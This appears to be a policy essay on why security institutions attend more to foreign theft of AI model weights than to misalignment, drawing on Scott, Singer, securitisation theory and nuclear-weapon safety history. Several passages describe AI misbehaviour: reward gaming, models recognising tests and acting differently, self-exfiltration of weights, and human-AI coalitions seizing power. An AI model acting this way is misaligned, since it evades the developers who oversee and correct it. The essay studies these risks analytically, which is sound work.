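# Why espionage threats are more legible to security institutions than misalignment

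## The two threats and the claim about them

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, can lose control of a model in two ways. A foreign intelligence service can steal a copy, either by breaking into the company's network or by recruiting someone who works there. The model can also act against its developers' intentions, on the company's own computers and with no outsider involved. Writers on national security now discuss both threats. One explanation for why security agencies focus more on theft is that it is more *legible* to them, meaning that it better fits the categories they already use to recognise, assign and measure their work. The term comes from the study of how states make societies readable to their officials.

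This one-sentence explanation combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. "Theft", "misalignment", "loss of control" and "security" also each have a narrow and a loose sense, and an argument that switches between the two can seem to prove more than it does.

### Model weights

Today's leading models are neural networks. Engineers train them on data instead of writing out their rules, and the training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the count as high as trillions. The model's behaviour comes from all these numbers together, so nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. A computer can still run the model from its weights, so anyone who copies them has the model.

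Toner (2026) estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes, which makes them hard but possible to smuggle out. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, adds that a thief would not need the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into the training.

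*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists two things a thief needs besides the weights to use a stolen model. One is computing power, which at the time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, the model's structure before training, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

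The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. Customers normally use a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs the weights elsewhere avoids both checks and can retrain the model for other purposes. The developer cannot take the copy back either. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one model, and arguably two, that were among the most capable of their time and had leaked irreversibly.

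Many of an AI company's other valuable assets are not files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can gather on secured servers, with the techniques behind them, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. One such technique may fit into a single sentence. The word "theft" fits weights most clearly, because there is one object to guard and a definite act of copying it out. Weight theft means the unauthorised copying of the weights by an outsider or a human insider.

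### Distillation

Distillation is a way to acquire some of a model's abilities without the file. A developer sends prompts to a stronger model, the "teacher", collects the answers, and trains a weaker model, the "student", on them. Google researchers introduced the method in 2015. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the traditional form, in which the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible outputs, not only from the correct answer. Developers now often use plain pairs of prompts and answers, and sometimes have the teacher grade the student's work. Companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

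The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, ran over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own. Members of Congress responded with a bill that labels the practice theft in its title, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

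Sokhansanj objects to the vocabulary. A distiller never enters the developer's internal systems, and the model remains a black box to it. Copyright is a poor fit, because the law does not treat an AI system as an author. Trade secret law protects what a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. The distiller does often break the terms of service. If it uses false identities to get around a ban, it may also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

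That is a legal argument, and a court or Congress might still reject it. The technical point behind it is less open to dispute. Toner, who regards the Chinese campaigns as a real threat to American companies, told the senators that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model and can only help a rival speed up or skip stages of its own training. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, denounced the campaigns in a memorandum that Asia Times quoted, but conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". So evidence about distillation is not evidence about weight theft, and a government could eliminate the fraudulent accounts without making the weights any more secure.

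### Misalignment and loss of control

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a model's goals, and with them its behaviour, deviating from what its developers or deployers intended. A "goal" here need not be anything like a human wish, as two experiments described by CNAS show. In one, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects while people judged its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Specialists call this specification gaming, which means earning the reward as specified without doing what it was meant to encourage. In the other experiment, the reward was sound. An agent learned to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it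 and ran to the right, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Neither system understood what its designers wanted, and no adversary had tampered with either of them.

Misalignment also differs from unreliability. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Better software fixes that kind of fault, but making a misaligned system more capable can make matters worse. If a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, a more capable version may only find them more efficiently. Testing may not reveal the fault either, because the intended and learned goals can produce the same behaviour until conditions change.

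Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to cover whether a system's effects on society are good. CNAS uses the narrower sense, which suits a comparison with theft better because it covers only whether developers and deployers got the system they intended.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it, whatever the system's goals. Published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a lower threshold. It covers the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and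 it lists misalignment as one possible source (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes both temporary and permanent loss.

The choice among these definitions affects which cases are counted. An agent that runs outside its limits for some days until engineers shut it down might qualify under a definition that includes temporary loss of control, but would hardly qualify under the 2026 Safety Report's. This difference directly affects how the AI agent incidents of 2026 are counted.

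Misalignment and loss of control can also occur separately. If operators notice that a model is misaligned and switch it off, they have kept control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control for reasons other than misalignment, and that this doesn't require an AI system to gain control, because enough disruption would suffice.

### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent: safety is protection against unintended harm, while security is protection against an adversary who means to do harm. They illustrate the difference with Alice, who sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short value computed from the message, which Bob recomputes from what he receives. If the two values differ, noise has corrupted the message. This method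 fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a value that depends on both the message and a secret key she shares with Bob.

Lin and colleagues describe a security problem as having an asset, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. They find all three in weight theft but no adversary in misalignment, so they classify model theft as a security problem and misaligned objectives as a safety problem. They admit that usage is unsettled. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, for example, counted malicious use as a safety issue.

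A model that conceals its behaviour is hard to place in this scheme. If it acts well when it detects a test and differently when it does not, it resembles Eve more than noise on the line, even though nobody sent it. CNAS notes that in some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed signs of recognising a possible test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for the preceding model. The two threats can also have the same result. A model skilled enough at hacking might copy its own weights to an outside machine, which specialists call self-exfiltration, and an unauthorised copy would then be outside the developer's control, just as it would be after a theft.

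In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues for dropping a related distinction, the one between misuse (people using AI to do harm) and misalignment. He argues that misusing an AI agent increasingly means telling it to do something on its own, after which events unfold much as they would with misalignment. The technical work also overlaps, because finding out whether a model will abruptly change its behaviour is nearly the same task as finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted by an attacker). He proposes looking for "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately, mostly without asking who is in charge within them.

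This argument is fairly persuasive as advice to engineers, and CNAS also finds that many of the same tools help against both compromised and misaligned models. Ngo extends the argument to governance, where it is weaker, because an agency needs to know whom to investigate and which law lets it act, and both depend on how the problem began. In any case, a claim about legibility concerns the categories that institutions actually use, whether or not they should keep using them.

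### The claim in five premises

Security institutions here are government bodies whose work is national security, including intelligence services, counterintelligence services (which detect and stop foreign intelligence services and the people who serve them), defence departments, and cyber defence agencies such as the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Other departments join in when a foreign state is involved. In the response to distillation outlined in Just Security, the State Department deals with allies and with Beijing, while Commerce and Treasury consider trade restrictions and sanctions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is harder to classify because it belongs to a standards agency but has a central role in the American government's testing of frontier models for national security risks. The claim is mainly about the United States, with Britain, the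 European Union and Australia as comparisons.

In full, it consists of five premises:

1. Security institutions act on threats that fit their categories.
2. Theft of a model by a named state fits those categories.
3. Misalignment does not fit them, and it has no institutional owner.
4. Security agendas therefore crowd out misalignment.
5. The legibility gap, the difference in how well the two threats fit, alone explains the difference in attention.

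Premise 1 is a general claim about organisations, and it would be false if agencies regularly took up dangers that fit none of their existing categories. Premise 5 would then fail too. Premise 2 could be true of weights but only partly true of distillation, because people dispute whether distillation is theft at all. The word "named" also matters a good deal, because a counterintelligence service has much less to work with when nobody can attribute a theft.

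Premise 3 claims both that misalignment has no institutional owner and that it is unlike anything security institutions have handled before. An institutional owner is a body that has the mandate, authority, money and expertise to act on a risk and is accountable if it fails. Officials might understand misalignment well and still not have assigned it to anyone. A government can also make an office responsible for a risk unlike anything the office has handled before. Finding a responsible office would therefore refute only the first claim.

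Premises 1 to 3 do not by themselves establish premise 4. If they hold, we may expect misalignment to receive less attention than theft. Crowding out means that attention to theft *reduces* attention to misalignment, which requires the two to compete for the same money, staff or senior officials' time. Perhaps they do, but some of the measures that keep spies away from a model's weights would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. To that extent, spending to prevent theft could help with misalignment.

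Premise 5 is a much stronger claim than the other four because it includes the word "alone". It requires that no other cause contributes much to the difference in attention. Rivalry with China could be such a cause, and so could an honest judgement by officials that they have better evidence for one threat than for the other. If any other cause contributes substantially, premise 5 is false, even if premises 1 to 4 are true. Premise 5 also doesn't depend on premise 4. If security agendas crowded out nothing, poor fit might still explain the difference in attention. A more cautious version, in which legibility is one cause among several, needs much less evidence, but we could infer much less from it about what would change if governments gave misalignment a category and an owner.

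## What makes a threat legible to a security institution

The claim that security institutions act on threats that fit their categories depends on what "fit" means. The term "legibility" comes from a study of forests, surnames and land registers, so it needs some adapting to apply to spies or weapons.

### Scott's forests

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott began by asking why states have so often tried to settle nomads and other people who move around. He concluded that officials wanted to arrange the population so that they could more easily tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion. He called this making a society legible, and he came to see permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers as part of the same effort.

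Scott's main example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The crown wanted revenue from its forests, so its officials reduced each forest to one number, the timber revenue it could yield in a year. Scott explains the method in a later essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class with the geometry of cones, and used assumptions about growth to work out how much they could cut. They did not record fodder, medicinal bark, birds or undergrowth, because these earned the crown nothing. The foresters then replanted the woods to suit their tables, with trees of one species and the same age in straight rows. For nearly a century this gave steady yields at low cost. Growth then declined steeply, because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had driven out the plants and animals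 that renewed the soil.

Legibility also depends on who is reading. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to nearby Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for local people, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a name that belongs to only one road, such as the state's name for it, Route 77. Likewise, the engineers who work with a danger can understand it perfectly well while an official has no idea whom to assign it to.

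Scott writes about states that simplify what they govern in order to control it. A security agency has usually not designed the threats it faces, and the question here is whether a threat fits the categories the agency already has. Scott's argument that official categories with the force of law change what they describe still applies. When France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them, and their health suffered for more than a century. Officials can therefore create legibility where there was none, but the measure they choose may cause harm.

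### Singer's formula

The best-known formula for threats from other states is J. David Singer's. In "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma" (1958), Singer, an American political scientist, tried to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union each read hostile plans into the other's weapons. He put a government's perception of threat into what he called quasi-mathematical form:

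threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

He multiplied the two terms instead of adding them, so the threat is zero if either term is zero. Suppose an analyst in Washington scores both from 0 to 1. A rival with large forces (0.9) and moderately hostile aims (0.5) scores 0.45. A weaker but bitterly hostile state (0.3 and 0.9) scores 0.27. Britain has nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, so its capability might also be 0.9, but nobody in Washington thinks it means to use them that way, so its intent and the resulting threat are both 0.

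Some dangers, such as an epidemic or a faulty warhead, could do as much harm as the rival. Such a danger has a capability of 0.9 but no intent to estimate, so the analyst can't calculate a threat score. An analyst who must write something down may enter 0 for intent, which ranks the epidemic with the British missiles, or may imagine an enemy behind it. Neither score shows how large the danger is.

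Engineers can measure risk without judging anyone's intent by multiplying probability by harm. If a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces formal risk analysis to Cold War nuclear engineers such as Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

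Security institutions use this kind of calculation too. The American Defense Department has a standard, MIL-STD-882, for removing hazards from its own systems where possible and reducing the rest. Singer meant his formula to describe how governments judge each other, not everything a defence department does.

### Securitisation

Neither calculation explains why some dangers get emergency treatment while others that are just as deadly do not. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde address that question in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitisation theory. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue through persuasion. A speaker with some authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of an object worth protecting, often the state, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. The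 issue is securitised only if the audience whose consent the speaker needs accepts the claim.

A threat can be treated as a security issue without an enemy behind it. The three authors give the example of the Netherlands, where the word "dikes" conveys the urgency that "defence" conveys elsewhere, although the sea has no intentions. They say it is easier to argue that something is a threat when the speaker can point to things people already fear, such as tanks or polluted water. They also expect a recurring threat to acquire permanent institutions, after which nobody has to argue that it is urgent.

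Nathan Sears (2023) used the theory to study ten attempts to present something as a threat to humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to biodiversity loss. He found that in the failed attempts, the great powers had prioritized national survival against a rival. Several attempts succeeded at least in part, including the campaign over the ozone hole, which involved no enemy.

The theory does not fully address institutional fit. A president may convince the public that a danger is grave even though no agency has the staff, money or plan to deal with it.

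### Six tests

The following list draws on these writers, and on work about organisations discussed below, but none of them proposed it. It is a working list of what makes a threat legible to a security institution:

1. A named actor. Someone has the capability and the intent in Singer's formula, and analysts can say who.
2. A doctrine. Staff share a written account of the danger and of the normal response to it.
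3. An office with authority and a budget. Particular people are responsible for the problem and can spend money on it.
4. An instrument. The office can do something about the danger, such as arrest a spy, impose sanctions or rebuild a faulty device.
5. A measure of success. Officials can tell a good year from a bad one, as the foresters could from their timber yields.
6. A political constituency. People outside the office would object if it closed. They are the audience of securitisation theory, provided they go on caring.

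Most of these tests concern what institutions have built rather than the danger itself, which risks making the argument circular. If having an office is part of being legible, then "legible threats get offices" is true by definition and explains nothing. Looking at the order of events can avoid this problem. If institutions act only on threats that already pass most of the tests, a danger that fails most of them should stay neglected. If an institution takes up such a danger and builds the missing parts afterwards, that premise needs changing.

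### Why planners counted blast and not fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings by blast and also starts fires that can merge into a single mass fire. For decades, American war planners carefully calculated the blast damage but left out the fire damage. In *Response to My Critics*, Lynn Eden (2006) defends her explanation of this omission from her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*. She attributes it to an "organizational frame", meaning an organisation's settled assumptions about which problems to solve, how to represent them and what a solution must look like.

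A frame of this kind strengthens itself. An organisation's history and goals determine which specialists it recruits. Those specialists build their knowledge into routines, which make similar problems easier to solve later. According to the Belfer Center's summary of *Whole World on Fire*, the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing led in this way to very good predictions of blast but, for many years, no organisational knowledge about fire. Experts outside the military reinforced this difference.

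Eden describes a briefing on the nuclear war plan where an officer reported results as percentages of targets destroyed. Someone in the audience asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer answered, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations", and continued the briefing.

The omission mattered if Theodore Postol and Harold Brode, the physicists who persuaded Eden, were right. They held that in most weather, fire from a large weapon exploded in or near a city would do damage at a greater distance than blast would, and that planners could predict both about equally well. In perfectly clear air, the distance at which heat can start fires grows roughly with the square root of the explosive yield, while the reach of blast grows with the cube root. If a bomb is a thousand times more powerful, its blast therefore reaches about ten times as far and its heat about thirty times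 as far, though absorption by the air shortens the heat's reach.

Eden's critics offered other explanations. Thomas Hughes suggested that planners found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would. Eden had looked for such feelings and found none. Hugh Gusterson thought that she had neglected presidential politics, and she replied that presidents left the details of damage calculations largely to the military. She conceded that research on the most senior officers and officials might change her account, and that she had not been able to compare American planners with British or Soviet ones. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether a different bombing doctrine would have produced a different calculation.

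The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) made a more damaging criticism in *Whole World on Fire*, a review named after the book. He pointed out that reliable methods for computing mass fires did not exist until the 1980s, and he blamed ordinary inertia rather than the conspiracy he took Eden to be alleging. Her later reply makes clear that her explanation doesn't need a conspiracy. But his point about timing stands, and an agency that leaves out what it cannot calculate may simply be careful.

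After methods for predicting fire appeared, fire predictions came close to entering the war plan in the early 1990s, but in 1992 officials decided not to rethink the matter. A lack of methods cannot fully explain that decision, although another group of researchers still disputed Brode's results. Eden's explanation is therefore stronger for this later period than for the earlier one, when the lack of a method is difficult to separate from the lack of interest in developing one.

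War planning met nearly all of the six tests. It had a named enemy, a doctrine, well-funded offices and the weapons themselves. But fire failed the test on the measure of success, which counted blast damage to targets, and having an enemy did not lead planners to include fire in their calculations.

### Accidental nuclear detonation

In February 1950, an American B-36 bomber developed mechanical trouble over British Columbia. Its crew dropped their nuclear weapon into the Pacific and bailed out. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes this as the first recorded American nuclear weapon accident and counts more than 30 further accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. The early accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the bomb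 until shortly before use.

That changed in the late 1950s, when designers began to seal the nuclear material inside the weapon. Only switches and similar devices now kept electricity away from the detonators. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two four-megaton bombs. On one of them, three of the four safety devices failed or switched on during the break-up and fall. A Sandia engineer later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

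The danger came from the government's own nuclear weapons, with no foreign state or other named actor behind it. Government bodies still took responsibility for it early. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer who spent three decades on the problem, dates an Atomic Weapon Safety Board to 1957 and an Air Force safety study group to 1957 and 1958. By 1960 the safety studies were a regular procedure, and in 1961 a presidential memorandum addressed responsibility for nuclear weapon safety.

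Sandia's engineers considered hazards together whether or not an adversary was involved. Their October 1961 report, published by the National Security Archive (2022), covers spontaneous equipment faults, faults caused by the surroundings, human accidents and deliberate unauthorised use. Only the last involves an adversary, who would have been an insider. The "S2C" in the title of Stevens's history stands for safety, security and control, which Sandia treated as related disciplines.

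#### The number

Agreeing on a measure of success took longer. One early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended that the yearly chance of an accidental explosion stay below one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. According to Weaver, agencies were using incompatible figures by the late 1960s. Some figures assumed that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of one happening. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

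Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, settled the matter in a letter of March 1968. Before a bomb receives the signal that prepares it for arming, he wrote, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime, in normal conditions;
- one in a million for each accident or other exposure to abnormal conditions.

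Walske also required that the chance of a nuclear detonation be below one in a million if the conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a crash. For a stockpile of 10,000 bombs, the lifetime limit allows a total chance of about one in 100,000. If 30 bombs were involved in accidents, the limit per accident would allow about three in 100,000 more.

Assuming an accident would happen also helped to divide responsibility. A bomb designer can't stop aircraft from crashing but can be held responsible for what the bomb does in a crash. If the bomb was poorly designed, the Air Force could no longer meet the standard by promising to fly more carefully.

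Nobody could check these limits by counting accidental nuclear detonations because, as Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record*, there has never been one. Sandia's safety group also found that too few weapons had been in accidents to support useful statistics, so it used the limits as design targets. Engineers surround the detonators with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A switch in the barrier, called a strong link, passes the arming signal only after it has received a complex pattern that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Because a fierce enough fire could still break the barrier, the bomb also has a weak link, a vital part that fails at a lower temperature and disables the bomb before the barrier gives way.

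If two such safety systems each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if one accident in 100,000 involves a fire that defeats both systems at once, the combined chance rises to about 11 in a million, eleven times Walske's limit. The one-in-a-million figure made the danger manageable for officials without quite measuring it. Stevens himself wrote, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, that the public should accept that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

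Khlaaf and Myers West write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. Walske's criteria don't fit that description well, because an official set them in a letter that the government declassified only later. The criteria lasted anyway, and a Department of Defense manual (1996) issued nearly three decades later still has chapters on safety standards, criteria and responsibilities. The Department of Defense sets the numerical criteria, and the Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, puts them into practice.

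#### The resistance

A nuclear weapon must always work when a president orders its use and never work otherwise. The armed services had reason to resist added safety devices, because each one is another part that can fail in war. The Army objected to Sandia's new switches for missile warheads on those grounds in the late 1950s. The name "goofproofers" added to the resistance, and Air Force officers told the engineers that the service had no personnel who goofed off.

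In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon were unsafe enough to need retirement or refitting. The reaction in Washington was "mostly delaying actions", according to Stevens. Sandia staff showed officials a board of burnt and crushed weapon parts to show how the old safeguards failed, and some officials were furious because they took it as an attack on how they ran the stockpile. By 1990, only half of the weapons had the new safety design, according to Weaver.

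Outside pressure then sped up the work. Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* reported on the dangers of a missile that bombers carried while on alert. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had banned loading that missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. So for more than twenty years, nuclear weapon safety had offices, a doctrine, instruments and a number, but a weak constituency, and the work went slowly.

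In this case, having an adversary, if anything, made it harder for institutions to deal with a danger of their own making. Because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the United States kept aircraft carrying bombs in the air around the clock, which made accidents more likely. The rivalry also gave the services a reason to put readiness before refitting, and Weaver writes that attention shifted away from the Soviet threat only as the Cold War ended.

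This case is the strongest evidence that a danger without an enemy can become legible, but conditions were unusually favourable. The danger came from a specific object, the bomb, which already belonged to institutions that had a duty to look after it and could inspect and redesign it. Everyone agreed on what would count as failure. Crashes left wreckage, and engineers could set fire to a circuit board and show the result to a general.

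### Pandemic offices

Pandemics lack such an object, and the White House has repeatedly changed its arrangements for them. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence in 2016. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons proliferation. President Biden restored it in January 2021. In December 2022 Congress established a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in 2023.

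Beth Cameron, who had led the original directorate, wrote in 2020 that the White House had closed it in 2018. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged one, replied that the work had continued in a different part of the organisation. If he was right, pandemics were neglected less than the changes on paper suggest. Even so, they no longer had their own office and were handled by a group that also worked on weapons, where there are adversaries to watch.

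In 2016 the Council's staff wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks, and governments have vaccines, stockpiles and travel restrictions to work with. But they can count cases and deaths only once an outbreak has begun, so a year without a pandemic looks the same whether the office did excellent work or none. Public demand for preparedness rises during an outbreak and fades afterwards, so it is weakest when preparation would be cheapest. The 2022 law makes an office harder to abolish, but a president can still staff it poorly.

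### Deudney's objection

In "The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security" (1990), Daniel Deudney argued that governments should be wary of treating environmental damage as a security matter. He was answering writers who hoped that the security label would bring the environment money and urgency. Pollution, he argued, has little in common with war, because it is mostly a side effect of ordinary activity, whereas states fight wars on purpose. Military organisations are secretive, hierarchical and inclined to buy expensive equipment, which does little to change how millions of people farm, drive and build. The security label also appeals to national feeling, although many environmental problems call for cooperation between countries. Finally, he doubted that environmental decline would often lead to wars between states, which would have been the most obvious reason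 for armies to get involved.

There are two main replies to Deudney. Richard Ullman had already proposed, in "Redefining Security" (1983), defining a security threat by its effects, as anything that could drastically and quickly lower a population's quality of life or seriously narrow its government's choices. An earthquake can be a security threat by that definition. The definition is coherent, but it leaves open Deudney's question of whether soldiers and spies are the right people to deal with earthquakes. Thomas Homer-Dixon argued in the 1990s that shortages of cropland, water and forests do contribute to violence. But most of the violence he found was within states, so Deudney's doubt about wars between states largely stands. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde included the environment in their theory, but they too preferred to keep most issues in normal politics, where people can argue about them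 openly.

The nuclear safety case is a partial counterexample to Deudney's objection, since a secretive and hierarchical organisation did learn to handle a danger without an enemy, through patient engineering. But he could reply that secrecy helped the officials who wanted delay, that the Pentagon moved in 1990 only after Congress and the press had broken through that secrecy, and that the armed services already owned the bombs. His objection is strongest where a danger arises from the ordinary activity of millions of people, and much weaker where it comes from a small number of machines and the government knows who has them.

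### Whether a threat needs an adversary

An adversary makes a threat easier to make legible. It gives analysts someone to study, gives politicians a reason for urgency that voters understand, and brings the problem to agencies that already have money and powers. Without an adversary, people have to supply each of these separately. This can be done, since accidental nuclear detonation had a safety board in 1957 and a numerical limit in 1968. Nor is an adversary always enough, since planners preparing for war with the Soviet Union did not count fire damage.

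In the nuclear case, accidents came first, then offices, then the number and the design methods that gave it meaning, and finally effective pressure from Congress and the press. Eleven years passed between the safety board and Walske's letter, and another 22 before half the stockpile had the new design. Sandia's staff provided much of the persistence. Stevens notes that military officers and Pentagon appointees changed jobs often, while civilian engineers could spend a whole career on the stockpile and still be there when an old design caused trouble.

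Security institutions therefore act more readily, though not exclusively, on threats that fit their categories. They can extend those categories to other threats when the failures are visible and someone keeps working on the problem for long enough. One well-documented success is not enough to establish how often this happens, and an office without a steady constituency may not last, as pandemics show. Misalignment also lacks an outside enemy, but that alone does not explain why a government has failed to take up the problem.

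## How theft by a foreign state fits existing security institutions

Theft of an AI model by a foreign state is highly legible by the six tests. China is the actor American officials name most often. Counterintelligence provides a doctrine, the FBI has a funded office, and the government can use criminal law, sanctions and export controls. Members of both parties would object if the work stopped. The weak point is measuring success, because an undetected theft looks the same as no theft.

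Most of this security system is older than today's AI models, so officials could apply it to model weights without inventing much. However, they designed much of it for classified information and government contractors, and frontier model weights are usually the commercial property of private companies.

### Two crimes

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996, when officials feared that foreign intelligence services were turning to commercial secrets. One of the two crimes it created, defined in section 1831 of the U.S. Code, *Economic espionage* (2023), is taking or copying a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or one of its organisations or agents. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

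Section 1832 covers ordinary theft of trade secrets, which can benefit anyone but the owner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014), prosecutors must also show that the thief knew the theft would harm the owner. The maximum penalty falls to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

Organisations face larger fines. The limit is $10 million for economic espionage, and *Theft of trade secrets* in the U.S. Code sets a limit of $5 million for the ordinary crime. In either case, the limit rises to three times the secret's value to the thief if that is more. This value includes the research costs the thief avoided, so a company that stole a model like GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, could face a fine of at least $234 million, though an American court might be unable to collect it.

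Both sections cover copying and downloading, so a thief commits the crime even if the developer still has its file. But the law might not treat the weights as a trade secret if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to protect them.

### The FBI, clearances and export controls

The FBI investigates these crimes and leads counterintelligence inside the United States under Executive Order 12333, which dates from 1981. Christopher Wray, then its director, said in January 2022 that it had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. It was opening a new China case about every 12 hours. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Justice Department asked Congress for an extra $73.2 million and 154 positions for the FBI's counterintelligence work, and another $95.6 million for its work on cyber threats. The bureau's current director, Patel (2026), put its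 total request at $12.53 billion.

Security clearances are meant to keep unreliable people away from secrets. Before someone may see classified information, investigators examine their finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. They used to repeat this every five or ten years. Under the newer system of continuous vetting, computers check criminal, credit and travel records and alert officials to changes. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all of its roughly 3.6 million clearance holders. Cleared staff must also report certain foreign contacts and trips abroad.

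Companies face similar rules. A contractor that handles classified information needs a clearance for its premises, a security officer, safeguards against foreign control and a programme to detect insider threats. Defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours.

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and the Commerce Department administers most of those that affect AI. Sharing controlled technology inside the United States with a foreign national who is not a permanent resident counts as an export to that person's country. In January 2025 the department issued a rule creating a control category for the weights of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Four months later, under a new president, it announced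 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, mainly because of objections to the wider rule, which also limited chip sales to most of the world.

### A recruited engineer

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer, posing as an investor, befriends an engineer at an American frontier AI developer. After paying him well for some months of consulting, the officer asks him for the weights of the company's best model. The engineer, who works on the servers that hold them, copies the file in pieces over several weeks and takes it abroad on a drive.

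| Stage | Who acts | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The FBI, perhaps after a tip from another intelligence agency | Executive Order 12333; a court order for wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |
| Copying | The developer's security staff | The company's ownership of its network and its contracts with employees |
| Report to the government | The developer's management | Mostly the company's own choice |
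| Search and arrest | FBI agents and federal prosecutors | Warrants from a federal judge |
| Trial | The Justice Department | Section 1831 or 1832, or the law against acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general |
| Response to the foreign state | The State, Treasury and Commerce Departments | Expulsion of diplomats, sanctions and trade restrictions |

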